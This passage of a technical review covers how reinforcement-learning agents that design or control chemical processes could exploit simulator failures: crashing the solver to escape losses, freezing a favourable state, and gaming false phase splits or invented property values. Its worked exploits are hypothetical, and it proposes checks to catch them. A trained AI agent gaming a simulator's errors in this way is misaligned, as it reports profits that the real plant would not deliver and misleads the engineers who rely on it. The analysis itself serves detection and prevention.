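Van Kalmthout and colleagues take the low error rate as a sign that the agent almost always chose columns the simulator could solve. The choice of settings may also partly explain the low rate. A solver can usually find a column with a given reflux ratio, but a column with a specified purity may have no solution. Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues (2026), in *Context is all you need*, describe design agents for Chemasim, the in-house simulator of the chemical company BASF. They instruct the agent to start each new column from a fixed reflux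 ratio and bottom flow, because that problem is easiest to solve from scratch, and to specify purities only later. The Aspen Plus study also included an agent that acted at random, but its convergence statistics cover only the trained agents. If random columns failed just as rarely, learning contributed little to the low error rate.

The agent clearly did not adopt a strategy of crashing the solver, although the penalty was low enough to raise the possibility. The four columns in the hand-built row cost €107 million a year, or about €27 million each. If a failed column incurred only the €10 million penalty, it would score better than a typical column that worked but produced nothing saleable. However, the agent could avoid even that penalty by leaving a stream alone, which cost nothing.

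### What the warnings leave open

Warnings were about a thousand times as common as convergence errors, and the penalty list doesn't include them. A simulator warning can be harmless, as when a stream has no flow. It can also mean that a property model was used outside its temperature range or that a material balance closes only loosely, and then the computed purity may be wrong.

Small errors in purity could be worth a great deal here because products below 95% purity earn nothing. In the hand-built row of columns, all five products have a purity of 95.0%, since further purification uses energy without adding revenue. Each product earns about €310 million a year on average, 31 times the penalty for a failed flowsheet. An agent that learned to economize in the same way would operate at the threshold, where an error of 0.1 percentage points could determine whether a stream earned that revenue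 or nothing.

The run with more warnings had a higher average profit, which we would expect if results with warnings overstated profit. But its best profit was lower, which is evidence against that explanation. The two runs also used different training settings, with only one run of each, so the higher average may have another cause. More frequent updates might have led the agent to good column designs that trigger harmless warnings.

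Van Kalmthout and colleagues do not test whether the results that came with warnings were wrong, so their figures do not show exploitation. Someone with the simulation files could begin by sorting the warnings by type and comparing the profits of runs with and without them. A more telling test would be to solve the profitable designs that had warnings again, from a different starting point and with a tighter tolerance, and see whether their profit falls. Runs without warnings could also be wrong, because a flash calculation can converge to a wrong answer and report success.

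### How other design agents treat failed runs

The Aspen Plus study grew out of Distillation Gym, an earlier environment that Midgley (2020) presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Synthesis*. The environment uses COCO, a non-commercial flowsheet simulator, with ChemSep for the columns. The agent chose only the inlet pressure, the number of stages, the reflux ratio and the boil-up ratio. On a similar hydrocarbon mixture, its best design earned $1,588 million a year from columns costing $119 million. An early attempt, shown in Midgley's slides *Reinforcement learning for process synthesis with COCO and ChemSep* (2020), earned $826 million and cost $671 million.

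Midgley defines the reward as revenue minus cost, with no penalty term and no rule for failed simulations. In the published pseudocode, the program simulates the column, subtracts its cost and adds revenue for any stream that is pure enough. A program that followed these steps literally would calculate revenue from whatever numbers a failed run left behind. Midgley reports no such case, and the working code may well check for failed runs.

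In Distillation Gym, the agent separates a stream only if its critic predicts a positive return from doing so. It can always stop instead, for a return of zero, so it has no incentive to crash the simulator to avoid future losses.

In *Transfer learning for process design with reinforcement learning* (2023), Gao, Yang and colleagues trained an agent to design a methyl acetate plant in DWSIM, an open-source simulator. The agent received a reward of zero for each unfinished flowsheet that converged, and a finished flowsheet's economic value. A failed simulation ended the episode with a reward of −€10 million. For about the first 3,500 episodes, an agent trained only in DWSIM produced mostly long, infeasible flowsheets, and the researchers noted that it struggled to learn from the failures. An agent trained first in a simplified simulator mostly scored above zero from the start.

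The same team divided negative rewards by ten to encourage exploration. This also changed the penalty for crashing relative to other outcomes, but the effect depends on whether the division applied to crashes, which is unclear. If it applied only to finished flowsheets, completing a plant that lost up to €100 million would score better than crashing. If it applied to both, crashing would score better than completing a plant that lost more than €10 million.

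Penalties can also make an agent too cautious. Recycle streams often stop a flowsheet from converging, but many separations are impossible without them, and a penalized agent may avoid them altogether. Göttl, Pirnay and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* by using a tree search, in which the agent tries sequences of design steps before committing to one. When a sequence led to a failed flowsheet, they deleted that branch and continued from the last feasible choice. The agent learned from the remaining branches which recycles to avoid, but still used recycles where they helped. Its designs separated 96–99% of the material into pure streams on average, depending on the reward and search method. This approach removes only the failures that the software reports, so a wrong result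 marked as converged stays in the tree.

In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Simultaneous Generation, Design and Control of Reaction-Separation*, Reynoso-Donzelli and Ricardez-Sandoval replaced the simulator during training with neural networks fitted to its results. One set of networks predicts whether a design would pass or fail, and the agent receives a penalty for each predicted failure. Failures include violations reported by the dynamic modelling software, vessels that run dry and controllers that keep oscillating. Replacing the simulator makes training much faster, but the agent could also exploit errors in the networks by finding designs that they wrongly predict will pass.

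Aspen Plus is still used despite being slow. *Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Improves Distillation Column Internals Design Optimization* (2025) describes an agent that sizes the trays inside a column, with a reward based on how close the column comes to flooding, or filling up with liquid. None of its reward schemes uses the solver's status, but the researchers dropped another learning algorithm because it kept proposing values outside the permitted ranges, which caused input errors. Van Kalmthout and colleagues had recommended leaving Aspen Plus and writing the column model in Python. *Reinforcement learning for distillation process synthesis using transformer blocks* (2025) does this with a rigorous model written in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. Such a model has no connection to Aspen Plus that could fail, and its programmers can decide exactly what the agent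 receives when the solver fails.

Language-model agents can read an error message and try to fix its cause. In the BASF system, the agent changes one thing at a time, runs Chemasim and checks whether it converged. It stores the solution as the starting point for the next run only if the current run succeeds, which helps keep a bad solution from affecting later runs. Not every system has such checks yet. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) lists convergence diagnostics, validation checks and troubleshooting as possible additions to its own system.

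### Four rules for a failed calculation

Unlike Midgley's agent, a controller in training usually cannot choose to stop. If the solver fails halfway through an episode, the training code needs a rule for what happens next, and each common rule can reward some unwanted behaviour. The examples that follow are hypothetical.

**Ending the episode with a penalty** works only if the penalty exceeds the cost of carrying on. Suppose a policy pays a cost of 1 at every step, perhaps because it has not yet learned to hold the plant at its target. With a discount factor of 0.99, each later step counts for 1% less than the one before. Continuing for ever then costs

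$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

If the policy instead pays the running cost for $k$ steps and then crashes the solver, at a penalty of $P$, the total cost is

$$C(k) = \frac{1 - 0.99^k}{1 - 0.99} + 0.99^k P = 100 - 0.99^k\,(100 - P)$$

For any $P$ below 100, this cost is lowest at $k = 0$, so the best policy is to crash at once. For any $P$ above 100, waiting longer always lowers the cost, so the policy should never crash. A penalty of 10 is therefore too small, even though it is ten times the running cost of 1, because crashing at once incurs only a tenth of the total cost of continuing.

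The threshold depends on how much of the episode remains and on the policy's skill. In a 60-step episode, like those of the stirred reactor in PC-Gym, continuing from the start incurs a penalty of about 45, and continuing with ten steps left incurs less than 10. A policy that could bring the plant to its target in 20 steps, with no penalty afterwards, would incur only 18 from the start.

A penalty of 50 is enough to stop the skilled policy from crashing, but an unskilled policy loses about 100 in reward over a very long episode, so it still gains by crashing. Because policies start training unskilled, they may learn to crash before they learn to control the process. Their episodes then end early, which gives them little practice at anything else.

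Raising the penalty well above the threshold solves that problem but can make the policy too cautious, which Göttl and colleagues wanted to prevent. A plant may run most profitably near a phase change, where flash calculations are most likely to fail. A policy trained with a heavy penalty for solver failure would avoid that region, even if the real plant could operate there safely.

Ending the episode with zero reward when the simulator crashes either encourages or discourages crashes, depending on the sign of the other rewards. In the PC-Gym reactor, the reward can never exceed zero, so if a failure ended the episode at zero, a policy that crashed on the first step would match the highest possible return. When the other rewards are positive, a policy that crashes loses the rewards it would have received later.

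Adding a constant to every step's reward can turn crashing from the best choice into the worst if policies can end episodes early, though it doesn't change which policy is best when all episodes have the same length. Robot training often relies on ending episodes early. In an example task in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an episode stops if the robot falls or leans too far, or if the simulator produces infinite or undefined numbers.

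Positive rewards do not entirely remove the incentive to crash the simulator, because a policy can crash it after a large gain and before the loss that follows. Suppose a policy can earn 50 by emptying a storage tank but must then spend 80 to refill it. If the solver fails between the two steps, the policy ends with a profit of 50 instead of a loss of 30.

**Keeping the last valid state** allows the flash-drum exploit, in which a policy makes the solver fail while the vapour is pure and keeps collecting reward for the frozen value. The policy can earn even more than it did in the frozen state if the reward still subtracts the cost of its current actions. Suppose a column earns 10 per step for pure product and steam costs 4 per step, a net gain of 6. If the purity freezes at a good value, the policy can shut off the steam and collect the full 10 as long as the solver keeps failing. With a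 discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever is worth 1,000, compared with 600 for normal operation.

Schäfer and colleagues also keep the last valid solution, but they use it as the solver's next starting guess rather than as its answer. A poor guess may slow the solver or stop it from converging, but the agent gets no reward for the guess itself. A training program could do the same and end the episode if the solver still failed after a few attempts.

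**Retrying with a looser tolerance** keeps the episode going with a real but less accurate calculation. However, it makes the simulator least accurate for the designs where convergence is hardest, and a policy can learn to choose those designs. If the retry allows an error of 0.2 percentage points in purity, for example, a stream with a true purity of 94.9% could pass a 95% price threshold.

Engineers may have trouble spotting this afterwards because the final status of each run is just "converged". The record needs to show that a retry took place and which tolerance it used. The two-stage procedure for columns in Chemasim is a safer kind of retry because it changes the route to the solution but not the required accuracy.

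## False phase splits found by flash optimisation

A flash calculation can satisfy all its equations, report convergence and still return phases that would not exist in a real vessel. The equations require each component to have the same chemical potential, or equivalently the same fugacity, in every phase. A component's chemical potential is the change in Gibbs energy from adding a little of it. Equilibrium also requires the lowest possible Gibbs energy, and some states that satisfy the equations do not have it.

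### A liquid that should split in two

Take a liquid with two components, and let $x$ be the mole fraction of component 1. A simple model of its Gibbs energy of mixing, per mole and divided by $RT$, is

$$g(x) = x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x) + 3x(1-x)$$

The logarithmic terms favour mixing. The last term is the energy needed to put unlike molecules next to each other, and any coefficient above 2 makes some mixtures separate into two liquids.

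At $x = 0.5$ the uniform mixture has $g \approx 0.057$. If it separates into equal amounts of two liquids with $x \approx 0.071$ and $x \approx 0.929$, each liquid has $g \approx -0.058$, so the whole does too. The split has the lower energy, so a real liquid would separate.

In this model the chemical potential of component 1, relative to the pure liquid and divided by $RT$, is $\ln x + 3(1-x)^2$. It is −0.058 in both separated liquids, and component 2 has the same value by symmetry. But a flash algorithm can also return what engineers call the trivial solution, in which both "phases" have $x = 0.5$. The potentials are then 0.057 in each and match exactly, because the two phases are the same liquid.

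Tightening the tolerance or checking the material balance does not reveal a trivial solution, because it satisfies the equations exactly and conserves material.

### The tangent-plane test

To find out whether a mixture of composition $z$ is stable, imagine removing a tiny amount of it to form a new phase of composition $w$. Per mole of new phase, the Gibbs energy changes by

$$D(w) = g(w) - g(z) - g'(z)\,(w - z)$$

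This is the vertical distance from the tangent at $z$ to the energy curve at $w$. If $D$ is negative for any $w$, the mixture can lower its energy by separating. In the example with $z = 0.5$, the tangent is horizontal and $D(0.071) \approx -0.115$, so the uniform mixture fails the test.

The negative value of $D$ is hard to find. At $z = 0.15$ the curve bends upwards, so small changes in composition raise the energy and the mixture looks stable if only nearby compositions are checked. As $w$ increases, $D$ rises to a peak of only 0.005 at $w \approx 0.29$, then falls to −0.31 at $w \approx 0.96$. A local search that starts below $w \approx 0.29$ returns to 0.15, where $D = 0$, and the program wrongly concludes that the liquid is stable. *Confronting the thermodynamics knowledge gap* (2023), a short course on computational thermodynamics, uses a similar curve to warn that a stability test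 can fail unless it uses a global optimiser.

The tangent-plane criterion goes back to Gibbs. Baker and colleagues published an extensive proof of it shortly before Michelsen (1982) turned the criterion into a practical algorithm in *The isothermal flash problem. Part I. Stability*. Until then, programs usually assumed a number of phases, guessed the ratios $K_i$ and iterated. Michelsen's algorithm tests stability first, with no guess from the user. It only has to check the compositions where the energy surface is parallel to the tangent plane at $z$, and it searches for them from one vapour-like and one liquid-like starting point. For a natural gas with seven components, one of the two searches found the new phase within 15 iterations at every point tested, including those near the critical point, where liquid and vapour become identical.

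The stability test also supplies a starting estimate for the phase split. In *The isothermal flash problem. Part II. Phase-split calculation*, Michelsen (1982) used this estimate to speed up the rest of the flash. *PTFlash* (2022) still describes a stability test followed by a phase-split calculation as the general procedure.

An older test uses only the curvature at $z$. In the two-component example, it detects instability between $x = 0.211$ and $x = 0.789$, so it misses about a third of the range in which the liquid should separate. For the natural gas, Michelsen found that it detected instability only in a small region near the critical point.

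The curve $g$ has just two dips, so the only wrong solution is the trivial one. Real mixtures can also produce false splits, in which the phases differ and the potentials match but another split has lower energy. Michelsen gives the example of equal amounts of methane and hydrogen sulphide at 190 K and 40 atm. The stability test correctly rejects the uniform mixture and suggests forming a vapour. The phase-split calculation then converges to a false split between a vapour with 2% hydrogen sulphide and a liquid with 89%.

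A second stability test shows that this answer is wrong. The true equilibrium is two liquids containing about 8% and 89% hydrogen sulphide. The error is easy to miss because a search from pure methane leads back to the 2% vapour. Michelsen added starting points and made the program treat the trial phase as a liquid, but noted that even this procedure was not guaranteed to find every negative value of $D$.

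### How an optimiser can choose the wrong solution

An ordinary flash program returns one solution, which depends on its algorithm and starting guess. In many design problems, however, the flash equations are constraints and the phase compositions are variables, so a mathematical optimiser may pick whichever solution of the equations gives the highest profit.

Suppose an optimiser had to maximise methane purity in Michelsen's example, with equal potentials and the material balance as its only constraints. The trivial solution at 50% methane, the true split at 92% and the false split at 98% would all satisfy those constraints. The optimiser would return the false split because it has the highest purity.

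Karacasulu, Jungen and colleagues (2020), in *Design with Equilibrium Processes Embedded*, addressed this problem at RWTH Aachen University. They considered models of the excess Gibbs energy, such as NRTL, a widely used activity-coefficient model. The correct formulation is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

$$\max_{T,\,x}\ \text{profit}(T, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \text{ minimising } G(\,\cdot\,, T)$$

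The outer problem chooses the operating conditions, here the temperature $T$. The inner problem finds the phases with the lowest Gibbs energy $G$ at those conditions. Engineers commonly replace the inner problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, first-order conditions that set derivatives to zero while respecting the constraints. This is safe if the energy surface has a single valley, but such a surface cannot describe a liquid that separates. The shortcut is therefore unreliable for problems where phase splits matter.

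Karacasulu and colleagues instead required the tangent to lie on or below the energy curve at every possible composition. For a phase of composition $x_1$ in a two-component mixture, this means

$$g(x_1) + g'(x_1)(y - x_1) \le g(y) \quad \text{for all } y \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1$$

A problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints is called a semi-infinite program. They solved it with a method that Blankenship and Falk published in 1976, which starts with a few values of $y$ and adds more as needed. In the example with $x = 0.5$, it could work like this:

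1. The optimiser, with no values of $y$ to satisfy yet, proposes the uniform mixture.
2. A global search looks for the composition that violates the constraint most. It finds $y = 0.071$, where the tangent lies 0.115 above the curve.
3. The program adds this $y$ to the list, which rules out the uniform mixture, and the optimiser proposes the split into 0.071 and 0.929.
4. Another global search finds no violation, and the program stops.

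The method is only as reliable as its searches. In *libDIPS*, which describes an open-source package for such problems, Lipow, Jungen and colleagues (2026) point out that even checking whether a candidate is allowed requires global optimisation when the inner problem has several local minima.

Karacasulu and colleagues tested their approach on flashes of two- and three-component mixtures with unstable phases. They then entered the optimal temperatures into Aspen Plus flash models, which failed to return the correct phase split in the chosen cases.

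This simulator error was observed at the conditions an optimiser had selected as best, but it is not an observed exploit. The optimiser worked with its own rigorous equations and used Aspen Plus only for the final comparison, so Aspen's errors could not have influenced its choice. If Aspen's wrong split looked less profitable than the true one, an optimiser that relied on Aspen would have moved away from the best temperature. If it looked more profitable, the error would have favoured staying there.

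The published abstract does not give the direction or size of the errors, or the mixtures involved. No full paper seems to have followed, since *Optimal experimental design for guaranteed parameter estimation* (Jungen, Laub and Mitsos, 2026), a later study from the same group, still cites the 2020 conference talk. The cases were deliberately difficult, so they can't be used to estimate how often Aspen Plus fails in ordinary use.

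Unlike this optimiser, a trained policy cannot set the phase compositions directly and receives only the solution that the flash algorithm returns. To exploit a false split, it would have to find feeds, temperatures or sequences of actions that make the algorithm return one. The Karacasulu study makes it more plausible that profitable conditions and flash failures can coincide, but it involves steady-state problems and no learning.

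### What a wrong split does to a reward

The methane example shows how much the effect depends on what the reward measures. The table is for a 100 kmol feed, half methane and half hydrogen sulphide, and uses Michelsen's rounded compositions.

| | False split | True split |
|---|---|---|
| Methane purity of the methane-rich phase | 98% | 92% |
| Amount of that phase | 44.8 kmol | 48.1 kmol |
| Methane in it | 43.9 kmol | 44.3 kmol |
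| Hydrogen sulphide removed in the other phase | 98% | 92% |

A reward for the amount of methane recovered would be slightly higher for the true split than for the false one. A reward for removing hydrogen sulphide would be six percentage points higher for the false split, with no real improvement in removal. If the methane-rich product sold for 100 per kmol at 95% purity or more and for nothing below that, the simulator would credit the policy with about 4,480, although the real product would earn nothing.

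Missing a phase split can also raise the reward. Suppose a tank contains the two-component liquid from the earlier example, with 15% of component 1 overall, and the policy is rewarded for each kilomole of component 1 it sends to the next unit. About 91% of the liquid forms a layer with only 7.1% of component 1, and the outlet draws from that layer. If the flash calculation misses the split and treats the liquid as uniform, each 100 kmol withdrawn appears to deliver 15 kmol of component 1 instead of 7.1, and the reward more than doubles. As with the out-of-date composition in the stirred vessel, a material-balance check would not reveal the error.

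In a dynamic simulator, the policy may influence which solution the flash finds. Programs often start each flash from the previous step's answer because this saves iterations. Suppose such a program checks only the local curvature. If component 1 slowly increases from 5%, the simulated liquid stays uniform until component 1 reaches 21.1%, although the liquid should start to separate at 7.1%. If component 1 then decreases, the program starts from a two-phase answer and may keep two phases down to 7.1%. Between 7.1% and 21.1%, the same contents at the same temperature can therefore have two simulated states, depending on how the policy reached that composition.

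A policy that earned more reward in the uniform state could therefore approach from below and stop at 20%. Real liquids can also stay uniform for a while when they should separate, so part of this behaviour may be physical. But an equilibrium model assumes no such delay, and the program could hold the wrong state for the rest of the episode. This exploit is also a constructed example, and no known published study shows a trained policy using a false or missed phase split. Recalculating each flash from several fresh starting points could reveal the exploit, but replaying the actions with a tighter tolerance would not.

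### Stability tests, global searches and their cost

Process engineers have known about these failures for decades and have several ways to prevent them. The simplest is to test stability again after the phase split. *Solving the UVN-flash problem in TVN-space* (Kumar and Rosen Esquivel, 2026) describes such a procedure for the UVN flash used in dynamic simulators, where the stable state has the highest entropy instead of the lowest Gibbs energy. The program tests the single phase, adds another if it is unstable, calculates the new equilibrium and tests again. It needs to test only one phase of the result, because phases with equal potentials share the same tangent plane. After at least three iterations, it also removes any phase that has become very small if doing so raises the entropy.

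The test starts from $n + 2$ points for $n$ components, so a mixture of six hydrocarbons needs eight. The program can stop as soon as one search finds an instability, but it must complete all eight before it accepts a phase as stable. A training run of 50,000 steps, the number used in PC-Gym, would need up to 400,000 searches with one stability test per step, and more if the integrator calls the flash several times within a step. Kumar and Rosen Esquivel note that even a couple of extra iterations per flash add substantial computing time in underground reservoir simulations, which may require millions of flashes.

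Using more starting points makes failure less likely but does not rule it out. Hua, Brennecke and Stadtherr, in *Reliable Phase Stability Analysis for Cubic Equation of State Models*, warn that conventional methods depend on their starting point and can converge to trivial, nonphysical or local solutions. *Reliable Phase Stability Analysis for Asymmetric Models* adds that methods using many starting points or random searches do not guarantee the right answer either.

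Checking every composition on a grid becomes impractical as the number of components grows. With steps of one percentage point, a two-component mixture has 101 possible compositions, but a six-component mixture has about 97 million, and a narrow dip in $D$ could still lie between grid points. Deterministic global methods are more efficient. They calculate a lower limit for $D$ over a whole region of compositions and discard the region if the limit is not negative. Otherwise they divide the region and repeat the test on each part, until they have found a negative value or ruled one out to within a tolerance.

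Such a guarantee can require a lot of computation when the flash is part of a larger optimisation problem. Jungen and colleagues used rigorous stability conditions to search for the best temperature at which to measure a two-component liquid split. With one uncertain model parameter, the calculation took 11 minutes on 96 processor cores. With two, it had not finished after 12 hours on 192 cores. Their problem is much harder than a single flash because it also involves searching over temperatures and parameter values, so these times do not show how long a rigorous flash would take at each training step. However, they suggest that formulating a whole training problem this way would be impractical.

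To reduce computation, an engineer can keep the fast solver and use the rigorous method only to check its answers. *Validated Computing Approach for High-Pressure*, a study of chemical and phase equilibrium, takes this approach. If the check finds an error, it sends corrective information back to the solver, which runs again until its answer passes. In reinforcement learning, the engineer could check a sample of states during training and every state the final policy visits.

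Complementarity formulations solve a related problem, which is how to let phases appear and vanish without if-then rules that disrupt an optimiser. A complementarity condition requires two quantities to be non-negative and at least one of them to be zero. For a flash with vapour flow $V$ and liquid flow $L$, one version is

$$T_{\text{eq}} = T + s_V - s_L, \qquad 0 \le V \perp s_V \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le L \perp s_L \ge 0$$

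The symbol $\perp$ means that the product of the two quantities is zero. The program evaluates the equilibrium equations at $T_{\text{eq}}$ instead of the actual temperature $T$. When both phases exist, $s_V$ and $s_L$ are zero and $T_{\text{eq}}$ equals $T$. When the liquid is too cold to boil, $V$ is zero and $s_V$ raises $T_{\text{eq}}$ to the boiling point, so the equations still have a solution.

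*Optimization of an Air Separation Column Using a Complementarity-Based Vapor-Liquid Equilibrium Formulation* (2022) defines an equilibrium temperature in this way and reports shorter solution times, and better convergence than an earlier version, especially near the critical point. The researchers used it to minimise the heat supplied to a distillation column under several purity requirements. A related journal article, *A complementarity-based vapor-liquid equilibrium formulation for equation-oriented simulation and optimization* (2023), applies the formulation to nonideal flashes and distillation columns in which phases disappear.

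These methods also need a way to select the right density, since a cubic equation of state can give three values at the same temperature and pressure. *An Equation-Oriented Approach for Handling Thermodynamics Based On Cubic Equation of State* (2010) adds constraints on the equation's derivatives to distinguish the liquid density from the vapour density. It relaxes these constraints when a phase disappears, because the equation may then give no separate density for that phase.

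Many solvers need the condition $V \perp s_V$ to be smoothed. A common smooth replacement gives $V s_V = \varepsilon^2/4$ instead of zero, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number chosen by the user, so a trace of vapour remains in a liquid that should have none. More importantly, complementarity formulations still rely on first-order equilibrium conditions. They handle a vanishing vapour well, but they do not search for a lower-energy split between two liquids, so their answers need a stability test.

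Even a perfect global search can return a false split if the energy model has a false dip. Jungen and colleagues show how badly fitted parameters can cause this in a flexible model. In their example, one parameter has a nominal value of −4.6 kJ/mol, and below −4.67 kJ/mol the model fails at least one of their checks against spurious phases at some temperature between 0 and 100 °C. They also cite reviews from 2017 and 2025 that found unreliable parameters in many published models of liquid–liquid equilibrium. *What Is the Number of Phases Predicted by Local Composition Models?* recommends enforcing phase stability while fitting the parameters. If a false split remains in the fitted model, every correct flash algorithm will find it, so replaying a policy's actions with a different algorithm will not reveal the error.

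## Property packages asked for values outside their range

A flash algorithm gets every density and fugacity from the property package, so a bad value from the package can make the result wrong even if the algorithm works correctly. This can happen when the package must return properties for a liquid or vapour that cannot exist at the current temperature and pressure, or when it uses a fitted formula at conditions far from the data behind it. No known published study shows a trained policy exploiting either error. The descriptions of software behaviour here come from documentation and developers' accounts, and the exploits are constructed examples.

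### When a cubic equation has no liquid root

Equations of state usually give pressure as a function of temperature and density, but a simulator usually needs the reverse. Penn State's *Solution Techniques for Cubic Expressions and Root Finding* explains that the typical problem is to find the volume at a given pressure and temperature. For a cubic equation of state, this means finding the real roots of a cubic polynomial, which can have one or three.

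The van der Waals equation, the oldest of the family, shows what happens. With pressure, temperature and density each divided by their values at the critical point, it reads

$$P = \frac{8T\rho}{3-\rho} - 3\rho^2$$

At a temperature of 0.9, the fluid boils at a pressure of about 0.65. The roots at three pressures are:

| Pressure | Density roots | Phases available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.14 | vapour only |
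| 0.65 | 0.43, 0.92, 1.66 | vapour and liquid |
| 0.80 | 1.72 | liquid only |

The middle root at the boiling pressure has no physical meaning, because the density there would fall as the pressure rose. The liquid root exists only above a pressure of 0.42, and the vapour root only below 0.72.

A flash calculation can easily need a root that doesn't exist. It starts from guessed compositions for both phases before establishing whether both exist, and a poor guess can describe a liquid that would be stable only at a much higher pressure. COMSOL's *Thermodynamic Models*, part of the manual for a commercial simulation package, defines the liquid density as the highest root and the vapour density as the lowest, so the two are equal when there is only one root. At a pressure of 0.30, the "liquid" would then have the density of the vapour, less than a tenth that of a liquid at its boiling point.

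The flash may then converge to the trivial solution, in which every ratio $K_i$ equals 1. *Pseudo-Extrapolation Algorithm for General Equation of State Model* (2011) describes how the loss of roots can lead to such ratios, and then to a failed calculation or a wrong solution. Losing roots also makes the solution path non-smooth, which is a problem for Newton's method. Just before the liquid root disappears, a tiny change in pressure produces a very large change in density, so a Newton step based on that slope can land far from the answer. Poling and colleagues proposed a way to avoid trivial roots and spurious derivatives in *Thermodynamic Properties From A Cubic Equation Of State* (1981), and tried it on distillation calculations.

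### An exception or an invented density

In *TEA's pseudo properties & cubic EOS*, a forum discussion between two simulator developers, Daniel explained that the open-source simulator DWSIM threw an exception and stopped the calculation when the flash requested a phase with no root. TEA, the property package of the COCO simulator, instead returned "pseudo-properties", which are invented values for a phase that does not exist. Daniel wanted to know how TEA calculated them.

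TEA's developer replied that the package used a method published by Mathias, Boston and Watanasiri in 1984, but called it less than ideal. The developer said it was better to use Michelsen's stability analysis to start the flash from a good guess, which avoids evaluating a phase where it does not exist. Daniel agreed and added that Michelsen's book recommends always taking the root with the lowest Gibbs energy, regardless of the phase's current label. Daniel had programmed these methods for DWSIM but did not use them because they were very slow.

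DWSIM now has pseudo-properties too. *PRCheck Root Method*, in its version 10 documentation, describes a routine based on the 1984 paper. The routine checks whether a root lies in the allowed region for the requested phase and, if not, generates a "pseudo-root" so that the flash can continue.

Whether a property package raises an exception for a missing root or invents one affects what an agent learns from the same chemistry. Under a penalty like the €10 million that Gao and colleagues set for failed DWSIM simulations, an exception would sharply lower the agent's reward, while an invented root might let the same flowsheet converge and earn a profit.

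### How the invention works

The basic idea is to follow the equation of state while it behaves like the requested phase, then continue along a simpler curve that always has a solution. Invensys Systems' *Thermodynamic process control based on pseudo-density root for equation of state*, a patent that builds on the 1984 paper, describes one version in detail.

For a liquid, the program finds the point on the pressure–density curve where the tangent passes through the origin:

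$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \rho} = \frac{P}{\rho}$$

Below the pressure at this departure point, $P_d$, it replaces the equation of state with a quadratic:

$$P = P_d + b(\rho - \rho_d) + c(\rho - \rho_d)^2$$

The constant $b$ is the slope at the departure point, so the two curves join without a kink. A second departure point and quadratic serve the same purpose for a vapour whose pressure is too high. Invensys Systems chose quadratics partly because a computer generally solves them faster than the logarithmic formulas used elsewhere.

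In the van der Waals example, the liquid departure point has a density of 1.45 and a pressure of 0.43, just above the pressure where the liquid root vanishes. With $c$ set to zero to simplify the arithmetic, the extension is the tangent itself, which runs straight to the origin and gives a positive density for any positive pressure. At a pressure of 0.30, the extension gives a liquid density of 1.02, although the only real root is the vapour's, at 0.14.

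The invented liquid keeps the two phases distinct, so the ratios $K_i$ do not all become 1. It also changes smoothly with pressure, which gives Newton's method a usable slope. The flash calculation can then adjust its estimates until it reaches compositions for which both phases exist, or until one phase disappears. If this succeeds, the final answer contains no invented values.

Stateva and Tsvetkov (1992), in *Influence of Thermophysical Properties Extrapolation, in the Course of Iterative Calculations*, judged extrapolation methods by whether they help the larger calculation converge and whether the solution it reaches is accurate. They used the contraction-mapping principle, under which an iteration converges if each pass brings any two guesses closer together. Such an iteration converges whether or not its property values are physically correct, so an extrapolation can help the calculation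 converge and still give an inaccurate solution.

### When an invented value survives

Bluck, Xu and colleagues report in *Reliable Extrapolation of Equation of State Thermodynamic Properties* that flash calculations temporarily converged while still using invented densities. Their method, developed at Invensys, needed fewer than five Newton iterations on average over a wide range of temperatures and pressures, but could need ten close to the critical point. In those cases, the flash found what they call an artificial equilibrium solution within the first five iterations, using an invented density for at least one phase, and usually took a few more iterations to reach the true solution.

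A program that stopped after five iterations to save time could return the artificial solution. The error might be small, since Bluck and colleagues describe the artificial density as close to the real one in these cases. Far from the critical point, the error can be much larger. In the van der Waals example, the artificial liquid is seven times as dense as the vapour that would actually exist.

Suppose a policy controls a pump after a flash drum, and its reward subtracts the cost of electricity. For a small rise in pressure, the minimum work per mole is the molar volume times the pressure increase. If the simulator's final answer still used the invented liquid, the electricity cost would cover only about a seventh of the work that the real vapour requires. The policy could then lower the drum pressure until the liquid root vanished and move material to higher pressure very cheaply. A real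 pump would fill with vapour and probably be damaged.

Putting the invented density of 1.02 back into the van der Waals equation would reveal the error, because it gives a pressure of 0.59, nearly twice the requested 0.30. DWSIM's routine returns a pressure along with the root. This pressure equals the requested one when the routine has made no correction, so a difference between them would suggest that the root is invented. Replaying the actions with a tighter tolerance would help if the flash had stopped too early, but not if the program accepted invented densities as final.

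Some equation-oriented models relax their density constraints when a phase disappears. *Cubic Smooth Vapor-Liquid Equilibrium Formulation (CubicComplementarityVLE)*, a page in the documentation for the open-source modelling framework IDAES, describes such a constraint on the second derivative of the cubic. When the constraint is relaxed, the density of an absent liquid may come from any root. This does no harm because nothing in the plant has that density, although smoothing can leave a trace of flow in the absent phase.

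### Too many roots

Cubic equations of state are popular partly because their roots are easy to classify. More accurate equations can have additional roots with no physical meaning. The 2021 talk *Avoiding Artifacts in Non-Cubic Equations of State* calls these roots artifacts and reports that they can undermine process simulations, especially when engineers extend an equation from pure substances to mixtures. Using only cubic equations would avoid the artifacts but reduce accuracy. The talk recommends giving each term of an equation a sound physical basis, so that artifacts appear only at conditions far outside the fluid range.

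Monroy-Loperena developed a method that finds every density an equation of state allows at a given temperature and pressure. It found up to five with PC-SAFT, which treats molecules as chains of segments. An equation of the GERG-2008 type, a family designed for natural gas, gave seven for a mixture of equal parts nitrogen and argon. One of the tests used cyclohexane at 120 K, far below its freezing point of about 280 K. A plant would never contain liquid cyclohexane at that temperature, but a solver could pass through it on the way to a solution, and a policy controlling a powerful simulated refrigerator might reach it too.

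With five roots, the highest may be an artifact, so it is no longer safe to take it as the liquid. A program that starts each density search from the previous step's answer may also keep following a false root after the policy has returned the plant to normal conditions, if that root still exists there. Monroy-Loperena recommends listing all the roots whenever a missing one could affect a phase calculation.

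### A heat-capacity polynomial beyond its range

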